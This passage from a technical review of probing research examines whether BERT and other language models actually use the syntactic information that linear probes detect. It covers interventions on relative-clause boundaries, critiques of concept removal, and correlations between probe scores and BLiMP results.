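To find how BERT encodes the boundary, the researchers generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, along with control sentences with similar words but no relative clause. They trained linear classifiers to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one. "Book" is inside in "my cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside in "my cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the classifiers could not rely on the word itself. All the verbs were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, which made the classifiers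 unlikely to pick up agreement instead of clause boundaries.

INLP produced eight directions, w₁ to w₈, at right angles to one another and each of length 1. Any vector is then the sum of its parts along these directions and a remainder r that they do not affect:

h = r + Σ (wᵢ·h) wᵢ

A positive value of wᵢ·h means "inside" and a negative one means "outside". The intervention keeps r, gives all eight values the same sign and multiplies their size by α:

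```
inside:    h′ = r + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ
outside:   h′ = r − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ
```

The researchers set α to 4. If two of the values were −0.5 and 0.2, the "inside" version would have 2.0 and 0.8, and the "outside" version −2.0 and −0.8. They replaced the masked verb's vector at one layer, let the remaining layers run normally, and calculated the probability of an error:

P(error) = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb))

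where the two verbs are "is" and "are". Their predictions depended on the sentence:

| Test sentence | Verb moved "inside" | Verb moved "outside" |
|---|---|---|
| the skater that the officers love ___ happy | more errors | fewer errors |
| the skater that the officer loves ___ happy | no change | no change |
| the officer ___ nice | no change | no change |

In the second sentence, both nouns are singular, so the verb is "is" on either side of the boundary. The third sentence has no relative clause.

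The results for BERT-base mostly matched the predictions. Without any intervention, the probability of an error on sentences with conflicting nouns was about 8 per cent. Moving the verb "inside" at layers 5 to 8 raised this probability, by up to 14 points at layer 7. Moving it "outside" lowered the probability by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but the probability was already low. On the sentences that BERT originally got wrong, moving the verb "outside" lowered the probability of an error by up to 16 points. The interventions caused no significant changes on sentences where the researchers predicted none, and random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

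Directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed agreement in sentences with another type, although less strongly. The five types included clauses without a relativizer, such as "the conspiracy the employee welcomed", so traces of the word "that" are unlikely to explain all of the effect. The researchers conclude that BERT has a partly shared, abstract representation of relative clauses.

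The middle layers of BERT-large (12 to 17 of 24) and of three smaller versions of BERT gave similar results, but a version with only two layers did not.

Probes could tell inside from outside with more than 90 per cent accuracy at every layer of BERT-base above the input embeddings, but the interventions had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues' main-auxiliary probes were also nearly perfect up to layer 11. A high score at layer 11 may therefore reflect information that BERT has already finished using, or information that it uses in a form this intervention cannot change. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, their method is linear and BERT's layers are not, so finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one.

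Even at layer 7, the "inside" version raised the probability of an error to only about 22 per cent, so BERT still favoured the right verb in most cases. The change affects only the masked verb's vector, and later layers can still use the unchanged vectors of the other words. BERT may also use other cues to find the subject.

The interpretation has a further problem, which the researchers do not discuss. They illustrate their prediction with "the officers that love the skater ___ nice" and expect more errors when the verb moves inside the clause. But a verb inside this clause, like "love", agrees with "that", which stands for the officers, so English grammar requires a plural verb both inside and outside the clause. If errors increase in such sentences, BERT is probably making the verb agree with a noun on the same side of the clause boundary, which is a cruder rule than agreement with the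 clause's subject.

In three of the five types of relative clause, the clause's subject is the noun that the clause describes. The other two types have a different subject, as in "the skater that the officers love", and the grammar predicts more errors only for these two. The researchers report averages over all five types, but separate results would show which rule BERT follows.

The intervention also treats the boundary as a yes-or-no property and assumes that relative clauses never contain other relative clauses. It therefore supports the narrower claim that BERT uses a distinction between main and relative clauses, not that it uses a full tree. The researchers suggest replacing the yes-or-no label with the depth of nesting, which would extend the test to sentences such as "the cat that the dog that can swim will kick could sleep".

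### Removal can damage other features

INLP relies on the assumption that the probe's directions contain the property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even in favourable conditions. Suppose the property has its own coordinates in the vector that predict it perfectly. A probe trained to maximize its margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples, will still use other coordinates if those also separate the nearest examples. Logistic regression ends up with the same kind of boundary if it trains for long enough on linearly separable data.

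Here is an invented example with two coordinates, one for the clause (positive means inside) and one for grammatical number (positive means plural):

| Word | Clause | Number | Clause after projection | Number after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (inside) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (inside) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| C (outside) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D (outside) | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

A probe that used only the clause coordinate would classify all four words correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that used the sum of the two coordinates would do so too, with a larger margin of √2 (about 1.41), so training favours this mixed direction. The last two columns show what remains after the projection removes that direction.

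Suppose the model predicts plural verbs from the number coordinate alone and never uses the clause. Before the projection, its predictions are correct for all four words. Afterwards, its predictions for A and C are at chance, so its expected accuracy falls to 75 per cent. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the clause. The removal is also incomplete, since the clause coordinate still separates B from D. A second round of INLP would remove the remaining clause information, but it would set both coordinates to zero for every word.

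Kumar and colleagues found the same problems in experiments on synthetic data, sentiment, tweets and inference between sentences. The more strongly the unwanted property correlated with the main task, the more useful information INLP removed, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When the classifier did not use the property to begin with, INLP either made it less accurate or made it start using the property. They name amnesic probing among the affected methods.

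Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Removing random directions controls for the loss of dimensions but not for the loss of features correlated with the property, because a random direction has no particular connection with it. As a second control, they gave BERT the correct label for the deleted property and retrained the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage. For visible words, accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, to 97.3 per cent, but only to 73.8 per cent for dependency relations. They infer that removing dependency relations also removed unrelated features.

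In the example above, however, this control would miss the error. If "inside" is coded as 1 and "outside" as −1, adding this label to the number coordinate that remains after the projection gives 1, −1, −1 and 1 for A to D, which are the original values. Accuracy would return to 100 per cent even though the model never used the clause. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated properties may be lost even when accuracy recovers, and advise caution about causal conclusions.

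The experiment on relative clauses is less vulnerable because it tests a prediction about a specific kind of error in specific sentences. Changing the eight directions did not affect "the officer ___ nice", which suggests that they do not include grammatical number itself. The method also does not depend on finding every trace of the property, since changing part of the encoding is enough to show an effect. A correlated feature, such as one that marks which noun is closest to the verb, could still be responsible if it matters only when the nouns differ in number.

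### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models use the trees that probes find, we might expect models with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models, including relatives of BERT such as RoBERTa and ELECTRA but not BERT itself. They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "many girls insulted themselves" and "many girls insulted herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For encoders, the researchers estimated this probability by masking each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities.

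They trained three kinds of syntax probe and applied them to the grammatical sentences. For each probe, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score:

| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| structural probe limited to rotation and scaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| probe that picks each word's head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

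None of the relations is significant. For the structural probe, a model whose probe score is ten points higher would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and the probe score explains about 5 per cent of the differences between models' BLiMP scores.

With 32 models, though, this is weak evidence that no relation exists. An adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. Many of the models also belong to the same family, as the four sizes of GPT-2 do, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent cases.

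BLiMP divides its sentences into 13 grammatical phenomena. After correction for multiple tests, only agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to was significantly related to any syntax probe (p = 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for its restricted version). For subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a relation, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and far from significant.

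Agarwal and colleagues doubt the exception because of a control probe that was not trained on syntax. It was trained to recover the distances between words' static GloVe vectors, using only pairs of words with the same part of speech. Its score significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms (p = 0.009, adjusted R² = 0.299). A probe can therefore predict performance on one phenomenon without measuring syntax, which is a reason for caution about isolated results. However, the control did not predict performance on pronoun agreement, and the structural probe's result there remained significant when the researchers added the control to the regression (p = 0.040), so the control does not explain that result.

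A correlation across models can show whether probe scores are useful for ranking models, but not whether a particular model uses what the probe finds. If every model relied fully on its trees, and the models differed on BLiMP only because some knew more irregular verbs, the correlation could be zero. It could also be high if larger models had both clearer trees and better grammar but no model used the trees. The researchers' remark that they found no correlation to investigate for causes is therefore too pessimistic about interventions, since a model might use its trees even if tree scores do not predict which models do best.

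Agarwal and colleagues also compared sentences within each model, which is more informative about individual models. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong. For four difficult sets, the researchers checked the one link that should decide the answer, such as the link between "prints" and "aggravate" in "the prints of every vase aggravate Nina". In three of these sets, most models had a mismatch in 40 to 60 per cent of pairs, where the probe found the link but the model chose the wrong sentence, or the reverse. If the probe and the model were each right half the time, independently of each other, the expected mismatch rate would be 50 per cent.

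In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the language models' own probabilities did on BLiMP and two other English benchmarks. They trained the probes on six text-generating models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 50,000 ordinary sentences and ungrammatical versions made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On BLiMP, the probes' scores correlated only weakly with the models' probabilities, at 0.23 to 0.31.

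A sentence's probability also depends on its meaning and on how common its words are, so it is an imperfect measure of what a model represents about grammar. The probes were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that they detect something closer to grammar than to meaning. But Wang and colleagues report no intervention that would show whether the models use the information the probes detect.

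Probing results and model behaviour also differ across the wider literature. Graichen and colleagues found that 85 per cent of 147 probing studies reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between grammatical phenomena. Behaviour varied much more on BLiMP, where the median model scored above 85 per cent on every kind of agreement but below 75 per cent on areas such as quantifiers and words like "any" that usually need a negation. The reviewers take this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing is not a reliable measure of whether models use syntax.

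The comparison is rough because the review codes each probing study only as a success, a failure or mixed, so a study whose probe does fairly well can be coded the same as one whose probe does extremely well. Studies that find nothing are also less likely to be published. Only 19 per cent of the studies in the review intervene on the model.
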